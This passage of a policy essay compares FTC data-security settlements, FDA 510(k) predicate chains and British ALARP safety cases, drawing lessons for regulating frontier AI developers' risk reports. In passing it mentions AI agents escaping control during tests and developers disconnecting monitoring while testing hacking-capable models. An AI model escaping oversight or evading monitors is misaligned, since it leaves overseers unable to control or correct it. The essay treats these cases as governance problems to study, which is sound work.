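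Most of this testimony comes from privacy lawyers and former FTC officials, who have obvious reasons to think FTC orders matter. It is good evidence of how lawyers advised companies, but weaker evidence of what the companies then did. Solove and Hartzog also report hardly any inconsistencies between settlements. But outsiders rarely hear about investigations the FTC drops, so they can't tell whether it excused one company for something it charged another with.

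### How "reasonable" security became specific

The FTC's demands on data security became much more detailed over about a decade. The table gives some of its allegations in six cases.

| Year | Company | Basis | Alleged failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Eli Lilly, a drug company | Deception | Did not train employees properly in data security |
| 2003 | Guess?, a clothing company | Deception | Left its website open to a type of attack that experts had warned about since 1997 |
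| 2005 | BJ's Wholesale Club, a retailer | Unfairness | Stored data unencrypted and kept it longer than necessary |
| 2006 | CardSystems, a payment processor | Unfairness | Used weak passwords and omitted cheap defences against common attacks |
| 2011 | Twitter | Deception | Had poor controls on passwords |
| 2013 | HTC, a phone maker | Both | Had no process for handling outside researchers' reports of security flaws |

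At first, the FTC held companies such as Eli Lilly and Guess? to their promises to protect customers' personal data. Then, in the BJ's case, it treated poor security as unfair in itself. After that, a company couldn't escape the FTC by promising less. By 2014, Solove and Hartzog could list 19 kinds of security failure that the FTC had objected to.

The FTC drew these requirements from industry standards and, Solove and Hartzog think, also from the written security rules for health and financial companies. Its settlements thus applied codified rules to industries that those rules did not cover. Experts already agreed that most of the practices on the list were bad. They agreed much less about how companies should obtain consent or use data, and the FTC had not set specific standards in those areas.

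The accepted standard changed gradually, as the FTC moved from enforcing companies' promises to imposing general requirements without announcing the shift in any single settlement. The standard became stricter, probably because the FTC, as the enforcer, wrote the complaints. AI developers set their own thresholds, and the worry is that they will gradually loosen them.

### The critics' case

In a settlement, the FTC chooses the company, writes the account of the facts and picks the legal theory, and the company signs. Neither side challenges the other's account before a judge, as it could in a lawsuit, and no judge explains which facts mattered. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law" of Data Security*, argues that this process differs so much from ordinary litigation that it probably produces different law, even if the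 results look like common law.

It is also hard to find a holding in a complaint. The FTC typically alleges that several failures, "taken together", made a company's security unreasonable, without specifying which would have been enough on its own. And since the FTC avoids close cases, companies can learn from its settlements that obviously bad security is illegal, but not how good their security has to be.

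Hurwitz (2016), in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law*, builds on such objections, including concerns about due process. He suggests that the FTC consider treating the lack of a data security policy as an unfair practice. This would be a much cruder standard than "reasonable" security, but a company could easily tell whether it had complied.

Some of the criticism came from inside the agency. According to PogoWasRight's *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*, Joshua Wright, then a commissioner, co-wrote an article in 2014 calling for formal guidelines instead of the "common law method". The article was about unfair competition, which the FTC had been defining case by case for a century.

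Solove and Hartzog reply that general standards, such as negligence, normally become more specific as people apply them. They compare the public comments on a proposed order to the briefs that outsiders file in court. Becker (2020), in *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice*, wants companies to use those comments to press the FTC on what "reasonable" means. But the comments arrive after the company has agreed to the settlement, so they are a weak substitute for an opponent. The critics are right that settlements lack most of what makes a judgment reliable, but that doesn't refute the claim that companies' lawyers follow them.

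### *Wyndham* and the value of complaints as notice

The hotel company Wyndham was one of the few companies to contest the FTC's claims in court. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009, took the payment card details of more than 619,000 people, and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud. According to the FTC, the username and password for remote access to one hotel's system were both "micros", the name of the system's developer. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never given fair notice of which security measures the law required.

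The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected this argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). Wyndham had insisted seven times that the FTC had issued no interpretation to which courts had to defer. The judges accepted this position and held that Wyndham was therefore entitled to notice only of what the statute meant, not of how the FTC read it. Wyndham had fair notice because it could have foreseen that a court might find its security inadequate, which should have been "painfully clear" at least after the second attack.

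The court gave complaints more weight than consent orders. It agreed with Wyndham that the orders "were of little use" for understanding what the law required, because they contain no admission of liability and concern the company's future conduct. Commissioners have to vote on complaints, however, so a company with practices similar to those in a complaint can see that its own might be illegal.

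The judges then compared the complaint against Wyndham with the older one against CardSystems and found a close match for every allegation in the older complaint. It therefore didn't matter much that the FTC had never said which of CardSystems' failures were decisive. This is like the narrowest account of a holding, in which a case establishes only that its particular facts lead to its outcome. Such a holding can be applied without knowing the judge's reasons, but only if the new case matches nearly all of the old one.

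In a footnote, the judges doubted whether it was fair to expect companies in 2008 to have read FTC complaints. The FTC's lawyer said a careful general counsel would have done so, but could not give an example of the agency telling the public to consult the complaints for guidance.

Lawyers drew different conclusions from the ruling. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2015) advised companies to take guidance from both complaints and consent orders. Orrick's *Third Circuit to Wyndham Part I* (2015) advised them to adapt their security programmes to consent decrees as well as to rules and guidelines. An analysis on JD Supra, however, argued that the court had refused to let settlements with other companies set the standard for Wyndham. This is closer to what the court wrote about the orders, though it gives too little weight to the complaints. In practice, a cautious company would read both the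 complaints and the orders.

### *LabMD* and the limits of a vague order

LabMD was a cancer-testing laboratory. LimeWire, a file-sharing program installed on its billing manager's computer, exposed a file containing the personal information of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file and tried to sell its services to LabMD. LabMD refused, and Tiversa later arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

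The FTC's administrative judge dismissed the case against LabMD because the agency had not proved that anyone had suffered or was likely to suffer substantial injury. The commissioners reversed that decision and ordered the company, which by then had stopped operating, to adopt a "reasonably designed" security programme.

In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order against LabMD. The judges assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's poor security was unfair. But they held that an order must state clearly what it prohibits, because a company that breaks one can face penalties of up to $41,484 a day. Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable* quotes their complaint that LabMD would have had to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

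The FTC had used similar language in consent orders for years. Google, for example, agreed in 2011 to a privacy programme "reasonably designed" to address certain risks. Companies that settle give up their right to challenge such wording in court. A clause can therefore appear in many settlements and look like established law, but still be rejected when a judge first examines it.

The opinion also helps to distinguish guidance from binding law. If the FTC proves in litigation that a practice is unfair, that practice becomes "in effect" an addendum to the statute. After an administrative case, the agency can seek penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing, though they can dispute both the earlier findings and the legal conclusion. The statute excludes consent orders from this power, so a company that ignores another company's consent order risks an investigation but not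 these penalties.

### The settlements since *LabMD*

The defeat improved the FTC's guidance. From 2019, its data security orders named specific safeguards, such as encryption and yearly staff training, and required a senior executive to certify compliance every year. Most cases still ended in settlement. Becker found in 2020 that all but one of the FTC's data security cases based on unfairness had ended in consent decrees. Messieh (2024) counted 47 cybersecurity cases in all in *"Reasonable" cybersecurity in forty-seven cases*.

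In 2021 the Supreme Court overturned another long-standing practice when it unanimously held that one section of the FTC's statute did not empower the agency to obtain money for consumers. The FTC had said that courts uniformly accepted this power.

The FTC can also reverse its own decisions. In December 2025 it set aside a year-old consent order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews, after the Trump administration had told it to review orders that burden AI. It has also withdrawn a Biden-era policy that required health apps to warn users about data breaches, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*. An agency can reverse a settlement more freely than a court can overrule a precedent, so a change of government can quickly weaken norms that took years to develop.

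The FTC still brings privacy cases. PYMNTS's *FTC Lawsuit Signals Regulatory Linkage of Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) reports that in August it joined California and Utah in suing the telehealth company Hims & Hers over its billing and data sharing. States also reach their own settlements. Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking* reports that California's privacy agency obtained nearly $3 million from FedEx and changes to the company's privacy controls. As more enforcers bring cases, companies get more guidance, but it is less likely to be consistent.

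### Who could enforce risk reports

The FTC's settlements show that documents can guide an industry without a court ruling if they all come from one enforcer. Lawyers studied the complaint against HTC because the FTC might accuse their own clients next.

AI developers' risk reports have no enforcer like the FTC. They resemble privacy policies more than FTC complaints, because a company writes them about its own practices and has an interest in making those practices look good. Companies published huge numbers of privacy policies, but the norms came from the FTC's objections to what some of those companies did. AI's closest equivalent to an FTC complaint is a critical review by METR, but a developer faces no penalty for ignoring one.

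The FTC could itself treat a false claim about AI safety as deceptive, but it would have to show that the claim mattered to consumers. That may be difficult, since few people choose a chatbot because its developer filters contractors' conversations for questions about biological weapons. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but unfairness requires an injury to consumers, and a catastrophe might mostly harm people who had never used the product.

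California's attorney general can already hold developers to their published frameworks, which is roughly the position the FTC was in when it began enforcing privacy policies. The EU's AI Office has broader powers but prefers private dialogue. It could do something similar without a formal decision by publishing a short account of each problem and what the developer agreed to change.

Any such enforcer would have less to build on than the FTC had in data security, because experts don't yet agree on how much testing or monitoring is enough for a frontier model. It could start with failures that hardly anyone would defend, such as disconnecting the monitoring while testing a model that is good at hacking. Its first settlements would therefore probably be easy to reach, but they would give little guidance on harder cases.

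## Medical devices approved by comparison with earlier devices

Companies learn from the FTC's complaints which practices to avoid, whereas each medical device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows onto the market can help a later one follow. Under the 510(k) route, the FDA clears a new device if it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device already legally on sale. The FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparing it with an older device, and so on, back to devices that were on sale before the agency regulated them. Researchers have traced many of these chains and counted the recalls, so drift is easier to measure here than in court decisions.

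### What clearance establishes

In 1976, Congress sorted devices into three classes by risk. For new devices in the riskiest class, such as pacemakers, it required premarket approval, in which the manufacturer has to give the FDA "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. But Congress couldn't take every existing device off the market while the FDA examined them, so it let those devices stay. It also allowed new devices that were substantially equivalent to existing ones, so that the makers of existing devices wouldn't have a monopoly. As the US Supreme Court recounted in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), this exception soon became the usual route. By 1983, nearly 1,000 of about 1,100 new devices in the riskiest class had entered the market through it.

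A new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. If its technology differs, the change must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness, and the device must be as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA does not assess how safe the predicate itself was.

In October 1982, Medtronic told the FDA that it intended to sell a new pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. By the end of November, the FDA had found it equivalent to older leads, but emphasised that it was not endorsing the lead's safety. Lora Lohr received one in 1987. Her pacemaker failed three years later, probably because of a defect in the lead, and she needed emergency surgery. When she sued for negligence, Medtronic argued that federal regulation blocked her claim. The US Supreme Court let the suit proceed, partly because the FDA's 510(k) process was "focused on equivalence,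 not safety".

The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health policy, reached a similar conclusion in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). Nobody had systematically assessed the individual pre-1976 devices at the start of the chains. Since 1990, the FDA has been able to demand clinical evidence for devices that use new technology, but it found 99.5 per cent of such devices equivalent in the 2005–2007 decisions that the Institute examined. The Institute concluded that the route could not become a real test of safety as long as equivalence to any previously cleared device was enough, and recommended replacing the route.

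Lawyers who defend manufacturers think critics rely too heavily on *Lohr*. Bexis (2017) argues that the Court's description fits the 1980s at best, and vLex's *Can What The Supreme Court Said About Device Clearance In Lohr* argues that the Court was describing a temporary arrangement. The lawyers are right that the FDA now reviews devices more thoroughly. But the Institute of Medicine was writing two decades after the 1990 reform, and the FDA still compares a device with its predicate instead of with a fixed standard of safety.

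A predicate therefore has practical authority without theoretical authority. The next applicant can rely on it even if nobody had good evidence that it was safe. Judges sometimes have to follow a wrong decision too, but the judge who made it at least considered the question it decided.

### How small increases add up

Suppose a reviewer cannot tell a device from its predicate when the new one is up to 5 per cent riskier. The law doesn't allow this increase, since the new device has to be as safe as the old one, but the reviewer has no practical way to detect it. If every device in a chain is 5 per cent riskier than the last, the risk after *n* steps is:

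*original risk × 1.05ⁿ*

If each step raises the risk by 5 per cent, the risk is 28 per cent above the original after 5 steps and 63 per cent above it after 10. It has nearly doubled after 14 steps and is more than four times the original after 30, though every device looked equivalent to the one before. Doubling takes about 70 steps at 1 per cent a step and about seven at 10 per cent.

A clinical trial at each step wouldn't solve this problem. If 5 per cent of the original implants fail, researchers would need about 120,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 5.25 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance. They would need only about 430 in each group to detect a doubling to 10 per cent. A manufacturer could therefore learn far more by comparing its device with the first one in the chain than with the latest, provided someone had properly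 studied the first one.

The calculation describes a worst case. Manufacturers also fix faults, and a chain of devices with enough improvements may not become riskier at all. But the vague test makes it easier for a device to be cleared when it is riskier than the one before it. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, notes that the FDA has never clearly defined "intended use" or the related term "indications for use". Reviewers have applied the terms inconsistently, and over time the agency has cleared greatly altered devices as equivalent to established ones.

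### The ancestry of a metal hip

The best-known chain ends with the ASR XL, a hip replacement made by the Johnson & Johnson company DePuy, in which a metal ball moved inside a metal cup. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced its ancestry through 95 devices. They observed that manufacturers could claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices as well as to whole ones. A company could then combine a cup and a ball that each had a record in a different device, even though the combination had none. The three researchers also objected that many earlier devices had never had a safety assessment, and that doctors had stopped using some of them because of poor results.

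The FDA cleared the ASR XL without a clinical trial showing it was safe. In Australia, where a national registry tracks joint replacements, the implant's high rate of repeat operations was evident after nine months, according to the article, as quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The rate then got much worse. By the time DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, about 93,000 people worldwide had received one. British data suggested that roughly one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

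In May 2011, the FDA ordered manufacturers of metal-on-metal hips to study their patients, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). In 2016, more than five years after the recall, it required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements. Requiring premarket approval is the closest the FDA comes to overruling a line of precedent.

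Long chains of comparisons are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* started with 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015 and traced their ancestry back through 771 links. One mesh from before 1976 had 183 descendants. The public record lacked evidence of safety for most of the ancestors, so nobody can say whether the later meshes were riskier than the early ones.

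### Recalled predicates

A manufacturer can use a recalled device as a predicate. Infection Control Today reports that a voluntary recall doesn't disqualify a device unless the FDA also ordered it off the market or a court found that the manufacturer had misbranded or misrepresented it. Nearly all recalls are voluntary, so a recall rarely disqualifies a device.

Kadakia and colleagues (2023) studied 510(k) devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the category for defects that could well cause serious injury or death. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA 510(k) Predicate Best Practices* summarises the main results. Of the 127 devices whose predicates the researchers could identify, 44.1 per cent had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Predicates with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as similar predicates without one to lead to another device with a Class I recall.

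The effect is large, but it doesn't prove that the new devices inherited their predicates' defects. Some types of device, such as infusion pumps, are more prone to dangerous failures, so a pump with a recalled predicate might have failed regardless of its predicate. Matching reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Everhart and colleagues (2023) examined a much larger sample, 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018. They used software to extract the predicates from the published documents and linked them to recalls up to 2020. Manufacturers had recalled 11.4 per cent of the devices for moderate or serious problems. The probability of a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls than for devices whose predicates had none. Fewer than 1 per cent of the devices were in the first group, so the estimate is imprecise,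 with a plausible range of about 3 to 16 points. Devices that cited more predicates also had slightly more recalls.

Both studies suggest that a predicate's record is a useful warning. A reviewer could look up that record in minutes, but under the current rules may still have to clear the new device.

### Predicates for medical AI

Almost all AI-enabled medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* identified 691 such devices up to 2023, of which 668 came through this route and only six had reported a randomised trial.

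Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third were compared directly with a device that didn't use AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one generation to the next, so software that looks for disease could trace its predicates back to software that only improved images. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 91 of the 141 main predicates for devices cleared in 2024 used AI, so about a third still did not. Four devices in five relied on a single predicate.

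There is little sign so far that this has caused widespread harm. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found recalls for 43 of 903 AI devices, typically a little over a year after authorisation. Clinical studies may reduce the risk of recall, but the estimates are too uncertain to tell. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9 per cent for a typical device without a clinical study and 3.7 per cent with one. The plausible range for the first figure is 1.6 to 16.8 per cent, which overlaps almost completely with the range for the second.

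### The case for the 510(k) route

Defenders of the route can point out that it is fast and that serious recalls are rare. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed 28,556 devices that entered the market between 2008 and 2017. The table combines its results with the review hours in *Lohr* and the target times in Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*, a guide to the FDA's agreements with industry.

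| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Average FDA review in the 1980s | 20 hours | 1,200 hours |
| Most ambitious target for a decision, 2023–2027 agreement | 108 days | 270–275 days |
| Recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

The figures make it hard to argue that the 510(k) route has put many lethal products into hospitals. In a newer sample, Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found Class I recalls for only 11 of 3,194 devices (*Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*). None of this shows that the lighter review makes devices safer, because premarket approval is for the most dangerous devices, which would have more recalls under any system.

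The share of recalls that involve 510(k) devices, which critics often cite, is misleading because the route accounted for an even larger share of submissions. According to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, 80 of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 (71 per cent) were of 510(k) devices. By the same review's counts, 510(k) submissions made up about 93 per cent of all the 510(k) and premarket approval submissions that the FDA evaluated from 2003 to 2007.

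Full trials for every device would also be expensive and make patients wait longer for small improvements. As the earlier calculation showed, a trial of ordinary size would miss a 5 per cent increase in risk anyway. Even premarket approval doesn't always involve a randomised trial, as Rita Redberg, who co-wrote the hip study, told UCSF (2013). She wants trials for high-risk devices, a much more modest demand that would have covered the ASR XL.

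The Institute of Medicine saw no public-health crisis, but it thought the available data on devices in use were too poor to show how safe those devices were. Recalls count only the problems that someone has noticed and acted on, so a device can fail in patients whom nobody follows and never be recalled.

The route has some protection against capture, because the FDA publishes summaries of the devices it clears and anyone can trace a predicate. But the agency also depends on fees from manufacturers and negotiates its performance goals with them. A draft FDA commitment letter for the next agreement describes goals that "FDA and representatives of the industry" accept, including average times to a decision. Under that draft, according to Innolitics, the FDA would have to state the basis for its objections in 95 per cent of the letters that ask a manufacturer for more information, with independent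 audits. This would give applicants better reasons when the FDA hesitates, but patients would gain more if the FDA also had to explain why a risky predicate was acceptable.

### Reforming the choice of predicate

In 2018, the FDA proposed encouraging manufacturers to use predicates no more than ten years old. After public comments, it dropped the idea of judging predicates by age alone. RegDesk, a consultancy, explains that an older implant may have a long safety record, while newer software may benefit from better technology. Everhart and colleagues found that devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls, which supports the FDA's decision.

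The FDA published a different proposal in September 2023. As Lockwood, in *FDA new guidance for predicate devices*, summarises it, manufacturers should choose a predicate that:

1. the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods;
2. meets or exceeds expectations for safety and performance;
3. has no known safety problems related to its use or design;
4. has had no recall related to its design.

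This would be a sensible rule, but the FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* is labeled "Draft – Not for Implementation", and even the final version would not bind manufacturers. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it as "under construction", along with guidance on when to require clinical data and what evidence to expect for implants. According to MedDeviceGuide, it was still a draft in July 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the priorities the FDA announced in October include AI-enabled devices and surgical robots.

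The FDA has made more progress with a less publicized reform. For some well-understood types of device, it publishes performance criteria that a manufacturer can meet instead of testing its product directly against a predicate. FDA's *Recent Final Medical Device Guidance Documents* includes such criteria. The agency could write these codified rules because it had already seen many similar devices. The rules also stop the drift for any property they cover, since the required strength of a screw doesn't fall when a weaker screw reaches the market.

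Robles (2026), in *Harmonizing Safety and Speed*, proposes combining human reviewers with an algorithm that flags devices with a high risk of recall. This would let the FDA spend its time on the doubtful cases, though a reviewer would still need legal grounds to refuse a device.

### Comparing a new AI model with the last one

AI developers have begun to make similar arguments. Anthropic did so with the scope clause in its pilot report, and the EU Code allows it through reference models. Developers mostly compare a model with their own earlier ones. *How medical device startups describe their products may affect clearance times* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a study of 239 startups, whose second products tended to be cleared faster when the company likewise compared them with its own first device.

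Drift could happen much faster in AI. In Everhart and colleagues' sample, the newest predicate was on average about three and a half years old, so 14 steps would take roughly 50 years. A developer that releases a model every two months would complete 14 steps in 28 months.

The comparison is also less reliable for AI. The FDA can compare one hip implant with another because both have the same intended use, but a general-purpose model has many uses, including some that nobody has thought to test. A small difference in test scores also does not imply a small difference in risk. If Larch 3, the invented model from earlier, completes one more laboratory task than Larch 2, that task might be the step that had stopped novices from making a weapon.

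Device failures are also easier to count than AI failures. Faulty hip implants fail in one patient at a time, so a registry can reveal the pattern while most patients are still unharmed. Copies of an AI model share the same weaknesses and may all encounter the same trigger on the same day, and there is no data from which to calculate a failure rate for a catastrophe that has never happened. The nearest substitute for a device registry would be a shared register of near misses, such as OpenAI's losses of control over its agents during tests.

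A company can withdraw an AI model within hours if the model runs on the company's own servers, whereas a surgeon has to operate to remove a hip implant. AI loses this advantage once a developer publishes the model's weights.

An AI regulator could keep the speed of comparison and limit the drift by requiring a full safety case, judged against a fixed standard, for every fifth model. In the example of 5 per cent a step, the risk could then grow by at most 28 per cent before someone had to assess it afresh. When a developer finds that it underrated an earlier model, as Anthropic did with its February models, the regulator should also require a new argument for any later model that relied on comparison with it. The FDA has no such automatic rule, and a manufacturer can usually keep selling a cleared device after its predicate is recalled.

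## British safety cases in oil, defence and nuclear power

British law gives anyone who runs a dangerous installation, such as an oil platform or a nuclear reactor, a general duty to reduce its risks as low as reasonably practicable. The operator must explain in a safety case how it has done so. British regulators start from that duty, whereas the FDA compares a new medical device with an older one, which may never have had a proper safety assessment. Over several decades, the British regulators' judgments about particular installations have grown into standards that later operators have to meet. In nuclear power those standards have tended to get stricter, and the British government now thinks they are too strict.

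### Piper Alpha and the duty to submit a safety case

Britain first used safety cases formally in the nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. The offshore oil industry adopted them after fires and explosions on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. The night shift had probably restarted a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve.

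Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation (Thompson and Taylor 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The older rules had prescribed particular equipment and procedures. Mansfield (1992) describes the plan to supplement them with goals that operators would meet in their own way and keep improving on as technology developed. Cullen also wanted to move the regulation of offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which was responsible for developing the oil fields, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety.

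The new regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reports that operators submitted 215 safety cases for existing installations and designs, all but one on time. Any installation without an approved safety case by the end of November 1995 had to close, according to the same journal's *Watching the World U.K. safety cases*. HSE was therefore a deciding body whose refusal of a safety case could stop production.

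Under the *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, HSE makes these decisions jointly with a government minister. Operators can revise some parts of an accepted safety case without seeking approval again, which could let small changes accumulate, but they must thoroughly review the whole case at least every five years. The FDA has no such regular review for chains of medical devices.

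### What "reasonably practicable" means

The legal test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway gave way. According to a summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, unless they could prove that this was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith said the risk had to be weighed against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The Coal Board had not shown this, and it lost.

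Parliament used the same phrase in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which covers employers generally. The burden of proof is still on the defendant, as HSE explains in its guidance on prosecutions.

This is stricter than Learned Hand's formula for negligence, under which a company can leave out a precaution that costs more than the harm it would prevent. Under the British test, an operator has to take the precaution unless:

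*cost of the precaution > k × expected harm it would prevent*

The courts have never fixed the factor *k*. According to a government taskforce's report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the nuclear industry in practice uses a factor of 10 where the risk is close to the most that regulators will normally tolerate, falling to 1 where it is very low. In the earlier example of an AI model escaping during a test, under Hand's formula the developer could leave out a $2 million cut-off that would have prevented $1.6 million of expected loss a year. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to install the cut-off unless it cost more than $16 million a year.

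British judges disagree about whether "gross" belongs in the test. Fingleton found that the test in an early decision was only whether the precautions were disproportionate to the risk, and that later decisions required gross disproportion. More recently, Lord Mance said in the Supreme Court that the phrase was "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". Lawyers disagree about whether his remark was part of the holding and therefore binding.

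Parliament has known about the uncertainty since at least 2006, when a House of Lords committee warned that vague concepts of risk might encourage excessive caution, according to SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*. In 2008 a Commons committee called for the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to review "reasonable practicability", but the government refused.

### How a measure spreads from one site to the next

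Inspectors rarely need to do this weighing from scratch. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, they can decide the great majority of cases by referring to existing good practice. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as standards "judged and recognised by HSE as satisfying the law" when someone applies them appropriately to a particular relevant case. That is close to the definition of a precedent. Say an operator fits detectors that close the air intakes of a platform's living quarters when they sense gas. The measure could spread as follows:

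1. HSE's inspectors judge that the detectors satisfy the law on that platform.
2. HSE recognises them as good practice, either in its own guidance or by endorsing an industry standard. Before doing so, it has to be satisfied that the standard takes account of risk, cost and technical feasibility, relies as little as possible on people following procedures, and clearly defines where it applies.
3. The next company to design a platform has to provide at least the same protection. It can use another method if it assures HSE that the risk will be no greater.
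4. Companies with older platforms compare what they have with current good practice and upgrade as far as is reasonably practicable. If the old ducts can't take the detectors, a partial solution may be enough.
5. When better detectors appear, or the existing ones become cheaper, HSE can raise the standard for everyone.

Operators benefit from this too. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an operator doesn't need to take explicit account of risks and costs again where good practice fully covers a situation, though it still has the legal duty. Where good practice doesn't fully cover the situation and an accident could harm many people at once, the operator must look for further measures. In such cases HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that a failure is improbable.

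Good practice written into an Approved Code of Practice has more legal force than other good practice. If a company is on trial for breaking safety law and did not follow the relevant part of a code, the court will find it at fault unless it can show that it complied with the law in another way. HSE distinguishes good practice from "best practice", which usually means more than the law requires. The EU's AI Code is more demanding as written, because it directs developers to go beyond best practice.

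A dispute about a reactor shows how strong these precedents can be. Hitachi-GE wanted British approval for its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which had a spent fuel pool on an upper floor, as is standard for reactors of this type. Fingleton reports that some inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) objected, citing Sizewell B, a British reactor of a fundamentally different design where lifts were limited to 30 centimetres. An inspector suggested alternatives such as a second lifting system or a ramp. One version of the ramp would have needed a 230-metre structure, and some of the alternatives would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much extra time and expense.

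In legal terms, Hitachi-GE distinguished Sizewell B, arguing that it was not a precedent for a different kind of reactor. The argument should have been easy, because a limit on lifting for one kind of reactor has little bearing on the layout of another. The company still had to make it at length because inspectors had started from the measure rather than the reason for it.

### Confidential cases and published assessments

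Offshore safety cases are largely confidential. In nuclear power, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes reasoned assessments of reactor designs, topic by topic, though it withholds sensitive details. A company with a new reactor and the company's critics can therefore read why ONR accepted an earlier one.

An offshore operator can learn from HSE's guidance that it should fit a gas detector, but it can't read the decision in which inspectors first found that a platform needed one, which makes it harder to argue that its own platform is different. Outsiders also can't check whether HSE required the same measure of every operator. They have to trust that its inspectors, who see all the safety cases, treat similar platforms alike.

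Confidentiality hasn't prevented norms from forming, however, because HSE states good practice separately from the safety cases behind it. Similarly, when a safety case contains trade secrets or explains how to defeat a safeguard, an AI regulator could publish only the measure it accepted, the situations the measure covers and the reasons for requiring it. HSE's system supplies the reasons least reliably, and another developer would need them to argue that its own model was different.

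Publication causes a different problem in the nuclear industry. ONR writes guidance to help its inspectors assess safety cases, but companies commonly read it as a list of requirements. Fingleton notes that some people even mistakenly call relevant good practice "regulatory" good practice. Companies with little expertise of their own find it safer to copy the guidance than to justify departing from it.

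### Standards that keep rising

Good practice in the nuclear industry often comes from the latest plant. If designers add a safety feature and the regulator comes to expect it elsewhere, the next plant has to include it, along with whatever its own designers add. Fingleton calls this "ratcheting up" and argues that it raises costs with no clear link to an increase in risk.

Radiation targets have moved in the same direction. The regulator treats a one-in-a-million annual risk of death as broadly acceptable for a member of the public. The standard model of radiation risk assumes a 5 per cent chance of death for each sievert of exposure. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a target dose:

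*0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, a year*

The average person in Britain receives about 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, which is 130 times as much. When the regulator revised its principles in 2006, it lowered its dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although it acknowledged that its estimates of the risk had not changed significantly.

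A defender of the regulator could say that this is how the law is meant to work. If most plants have achieved a lower dose, that is good evidence that a lower dose is reasonably practicable. But the reduction may have been cheap at those plants, so their experience is weak evidence of what it would cost at a plant with a different design. According to Fingleton, the expensive air filters added to the Hitachi-GE reactor during its assessment cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

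Standards rarely come down once they have risen. Bampton (2025), in slides on HSE's approach, writes that relaxing a control measure "will be exceptional", for example when a substance turns out to be far less toxic than scientists had thought. Operators also seldom contest requirements, because many expect adding a safeguard to take less effort than persuading the regulator it is unnecessary, and some newcomers fear that arguing will harm their reputation. Companies accused by the FTC settle for similar reasons, and in both systems a doubtful requirement can survive because nobody contests it. But the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months on a new building by arguing for proportionate earthquake protection.

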